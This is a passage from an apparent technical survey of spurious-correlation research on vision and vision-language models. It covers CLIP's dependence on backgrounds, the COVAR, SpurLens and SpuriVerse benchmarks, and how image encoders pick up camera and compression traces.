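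CLIP does much worse on the uncommon part of the dataset than on the common part. A large version scores 15.0 percentage points lower, and a smaller one drops from 67.9% to 53.4%. The dataset's makers attribute this gap to the backgrounds, but two later studies dispute how much of it backgrounds explain.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) removed the backgrounds. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each photograph, then cut out the animal, placed it on grey and enlarged it. If backgrounds caused the whole gap, it should have disappeared, but for the large CLIP model it fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They conclude that the uncommon photographs are also harder for other reasons, and that backgrounds may not be the main cause.

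The result still suggests a large role for the background, because removing it reduced the gap from 15.0 points to 8.5. The background's true share could be higher, since some of the remaining 8.5 points may come from imperfect outlines. With a less precise segmentation method, the gap fell only to 12.7 points. The share could also be lower, because cropping made the animals larger, which would itself reduce the gap if they were smaller in the uncommon photographs.

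The researchers also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline of the region to focus on. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this is weaker evidence against the background's role because AlphaCLIP still receives the background as input.

Removing backgrounds also raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0% when the correct label was used to choose among the outlined objects, but only to 86.8% without the label. Using the label made little difference to the CounterAnimals gap, which was 8.8 points without it.

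In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined which parts of a photograph led to each mistake. Their method groups similar patches, blocks the model from using one group at a time, and records how far the score for the predicted class falls. A mistake counts as background-driven if the most influential areas mostly overlap with the background.

By this measure, backgrounds caused 6.23% of the smaller CLIP model's mistakes on the common photographs and 7.26% on the uncommon ones. About 60% of all its mistakes were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah". Agarwal and colleagues also point to differences in viewpoint, size and pose, such as flamingos standing differently in the two parts of the dataset.

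The two percentages are shares of the mistakes, and the model made more mistakes on the uncommon photographs. Background-driven mistakes rose from about 2.0% of all common photographs to about 3.4% of all uncommon ones. This increase accounts for about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap, compared with about two fifths in the test that removed backgrounds.

The two studies used different CLIP models and counted different things. Suppose a jaguar's spots add 5 to the scores of both "jaguar" and "cheetah", and dry grass adds 1 to "cheetah". The model answers "cheetah" only because of the grass, although most of that score comes from the animal. Agarwal and colleagues' method would probably count this as a confusion between similar species, but removing the background would correct the answer. The removal test more directly measures whether a background causes mistakes, despite the problems with outlines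 and cropping.

Agarwal and colleagues also say that the photographs in CounterAnimals were sorted into groups according to CLIP's own accuracy. If so, the sorting itself creates some of the gap in CLIP's accuracy between the groups, and the size of that gap is a poor estimate of how much accuracy CLIP would lose on other unusual backgrounds.

### New backgrounds and smaller objects

Agarwal and colleagues made the COVAR dataset to vary one thing at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then changed the size, viewpoint or position of the objects, producing 396,000 images in all.

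The new backgrounds lowered the smaller CLIP model's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Part of the drop may come from the editing itself, as Alavi's placebo edits showed for other tests. The background caused 15.6% of the mistakes, more than twice the share on CounterAnimals.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 versions of CLIP and the related SigLIP models. The table shows six of them. B, L, SO and H are model sizes, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

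| Model and training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of mistakes | Accuracy, smaller objects | Background-driven share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 32.6% | 30.2% |
| SO/14, SigLIP2 | 63.3% | 25.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
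| H/14 at high resolution, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

Background-driven mistakes did not make up a smaller share of the mistakes of more accurate models. With new backgrounds, the correlation between accuracy and this share is 0.03 across the 18 models, or 0.38 without the model that has by far the highest share (both calculated for this reference). The more accurate models made fewer background-driven mistakes mainly because they made fewer mistakes of every kind.

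The two B models trained on DataComp-1B differ considerably despite having almost the same accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the better result to smaller patches, which preserve more detail. But among OpenAI's B models, the one with larger patches had the lower share with new backgrounds, at 14.0%, so patch size does not fully explain the difference.

Shrinking the object roughly doubled the background-driven share in most models. When an object is small, like the puck in a hockey photograph, the model has less of it to recognise and more background to respond to.

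A high average accuracy can hide such failures in CLIP too. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that CLIP's accuracy is 88.36% on NICO, a dataset of objects in various contexts, but only around 30% on a few combinations, such as cars in water. When CLIP labelled one photograph of a car "ship", the water and sky influenced the prediction most.

### Objects reported because of their usual companions

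The researchers behind *SpurLens*, who found chat models reporting pucks that were not there, also tested such models on many other objects.

The method first asks GPT-4 for up to 32 things that often appear with an object. An object detector then finds the images in which each candidate is most and least visible. The tested model answers three versions of the question "Is the object in this image?", and the candidate with the largest effect becomes the cue for that object. For the model LLaVA and the object "bird", the strongest cue was a feeder.

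The table gives the results for the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, using ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Model | Finds the object, cue present | Finds the object, cue absent | Reports a missing object, cue present | Reports a missing object, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2 (11B) | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
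| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |

All five models missed more objects when the cue was absent and falsely reported more objects when it was present. Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, did worse than the older Qwen2-VL on both counts. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it did better, reporting absent objects in 6.8% of images with the cue, against 13.5% for Qwen2-VL. The researchers warn against ranking models by these results, because the method chooses the cues separately for each model. Qwen3.5-9B is also a small model, so larger models from the same year may behave differently.

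Choosing the strongest of many cues exaggerates the gaps. If none of 20 cues had any effect and a model found the object in 90% of images, then with 50 images with each cue and 50 without, each difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the largest of the 20 would typically be about 11 points. The measured gaps were statistically significant against a random baseline, but the gaps in finding objects are probably overestimated. Reports of objects that aren't in the image are stronger evidence, because they are so rare without the cue that chance produces smaller differences.

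Three of the models also answered questions about photographs from Spurious ImageNet. They wrongly said the object was present in 9.5% to 12.5% of images with a strong cue and in 1.2% to 2.2% of images without one. These rates are far below the 71% of handwriting photographs that ConvNeXt-L labelled "quill", but ConvNeXt-L had to choose a class. Researchers also selected the photographs because they misled ImageNet classifiers, so the test is harder for those classifiers than for chat models.

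Prompting did not solve the problem. When instructed to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds, all three models more often reported objects that were not in the image, and LLaVA's rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking LLaVA to describe the image first lowered this rate to 5.6%, but it then found only 72.0% of the objects that were present without their cue, down from 85.2%. It may simply have become less likely to answer "yes".

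At least part of the dependence seems to come from the image encoder. Simple classifiers fitted to an encoder's output, without a language model, had an average gap of about 6 points in finding objects, similar to the gap for Qwen2-VL. This does not prove that the encoder causes the dependence, because fitting a classifier can itself introduce a cue, as it did with CLIP. The language model may also contribute, since Qwen2-VL reported an object in 6.6% of tests with a completely black image.

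### Questions chosen for their misleading cues

SpuriVerse covers a wider range of questions, including what people are doing and what the weather is like. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these mistakes to spurious cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these cases, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. In one case, models answer that a person walking with ski poles is skiing.

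All 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the 124 original questions, with the best two reaching 37.9%. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the questions were ones GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, and other models often make the same mistakes. Choosing test items by a model's errors had a similar effect on ImageNet-A scores.

The generated images with a cue are a fairer test, although the researchers chose these patterns partly based on the errors of three of the models. The 15 models' accuracy ranged from 23.4% to 51.5% on these images and from 64.0% to 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The two accuracies have a correlation of 0.79 (calculated for this reference), so models that were more accurate on ordinary questions were usually more accurate on images with misleading cues too. But every model was at least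 30 percentage points less accurate on the images with a cue. The ordinary questions were not the same questions with the cue removed, so some of this difference may be because the questions with a cue were harder.

Not all of the 124 patterns involve a spurious feature in the sense used here. Objects that usually appear together account for 33.1% of them. In another 37.1%, the model attends to the most prominent thing in the picture, such as a person jumping in the centre when the question is about someone sitting in a corner. This failure of attention does not require a learned association between the two people.

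Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the patterns and tested them on others.

| Fine-tuning data | Misleading questions, Llama | Misleading questions, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Original misleading questions | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with misleading cues | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
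| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on the generated images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on misleading questions, even though the cues were new to it. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, by 14 points for Qwen and almost 17 for Llama. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to ignore shortcuts in general, and that before this training they had relied on shortcuts to answer some ordinary questions.

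At least part of this has a simpler explanation. The obvious answer to every misleading question is wrong, so a model could improve by learning to avoid obvious answers. That habit would also lower its accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing in ordinary questions reduced this loss of accuracy but did not remove it.

Warning the model did less harm to its accuracy on ordinary questions, which fell by only two points. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features first and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the generated images with a cue rose from 42.9% to 58.1%. The warnings in *SpurLens* worked less well, perhaps because a multiple-choice question gives the model specific alternatives to consider.

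### Traces of the camera

Cameras and image-processing software leave traces in the pixels that people can't see, and these traces tend to differ by subject. For example, football photographs on the web are usually taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied whether image encoders learn to associate these traces with subjects.

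The study measured separately whether an encoder's output contains information about how an image was taken and compressed, and whether that information affects the encoder's answers. To test the first, it fitted a simple classifier to the encoder's output and measured how well the classifier could identify the camera, the lens setting or the type of compression. An encoder can do well on this test without using that information to recognise objects.

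To see whether the traces affect the answers, the researchers gave the encoder a photograph from one type of camera, such as a smartphone, and had it find a matching photograph from another type. The wrong candidates came either from the same type of camera as the first photograph or from a different type. If *R* is the share of correct matches, the effect of the camera is

$$\Delta_a = |R_{\text{same}} - R_{\text{different}}|$$

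An encoder unaffected by the camera would score 0. A similar test for compression and resizing processes images of either the right or the wrong class in the same way as the test image.

Models trained on ImageNet-21k contained more of this information than models trained on ImageNet-1k, and it affected their answers more. The link between compression settings and classes is also slightly stronger in ImageNet-21k (0.067 against 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1). Pre-training on ImageNet-21k usually raised mAUC, so the same data can reduce dependence on visible cues while increasing dependence on invisible ones. However, these models also differed in other details of their training.

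Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which researchers assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class, varied how often its training images had that setting, and trained a ResNet50 on each version of the data. As the link between compression and class grew stronger, compression affected the models' predictions more. Accuracy eventually fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same link. A model can therefore score higher by relying on a cue that the test set shares with the training data.

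The researchers also trained networks in the same way as CLIP on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images, which differed in how strongly the camera data correlated with the subject. The stronger the correlation, the more the camera affected the answers, but the amount of camera information in the encoder's output did not change in a clear pattern. Finding camera information in an encoder is therefore not enough to show that it relies on the camera.

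For ordinary models, the effect on predictions is noticeable but limited. In a ResNet50 trained on computer-generated images, the effect was 2.0 points for compression and 6.1 points for resizing, which Stojnić and colleagues describe as comparable to the effect in a model trained on real ImageNet photographs. These figures compare two deliberately opposed setups, so the loss would probably be smaller in everyday use.

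The researchers added a layer to several pretrained encoders, including CLIP, and trained it to hide traces of compression settings. The encoders also became less sensitive to traces of resizing and camera model, and they recognised objects as well as before. This differs from the Whac-a-Mole effect that Alavi found with backgrounds and watermarks, perhaps because all three traces depend on similar fine detail in the pixels.

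Changing colours, blurring images and removing colour during training had a similar benefit, and also raised a ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Part of that gain may be unrelated to cameras, since a model whose training included images without colour should classify black-and-white drawings more accurately.
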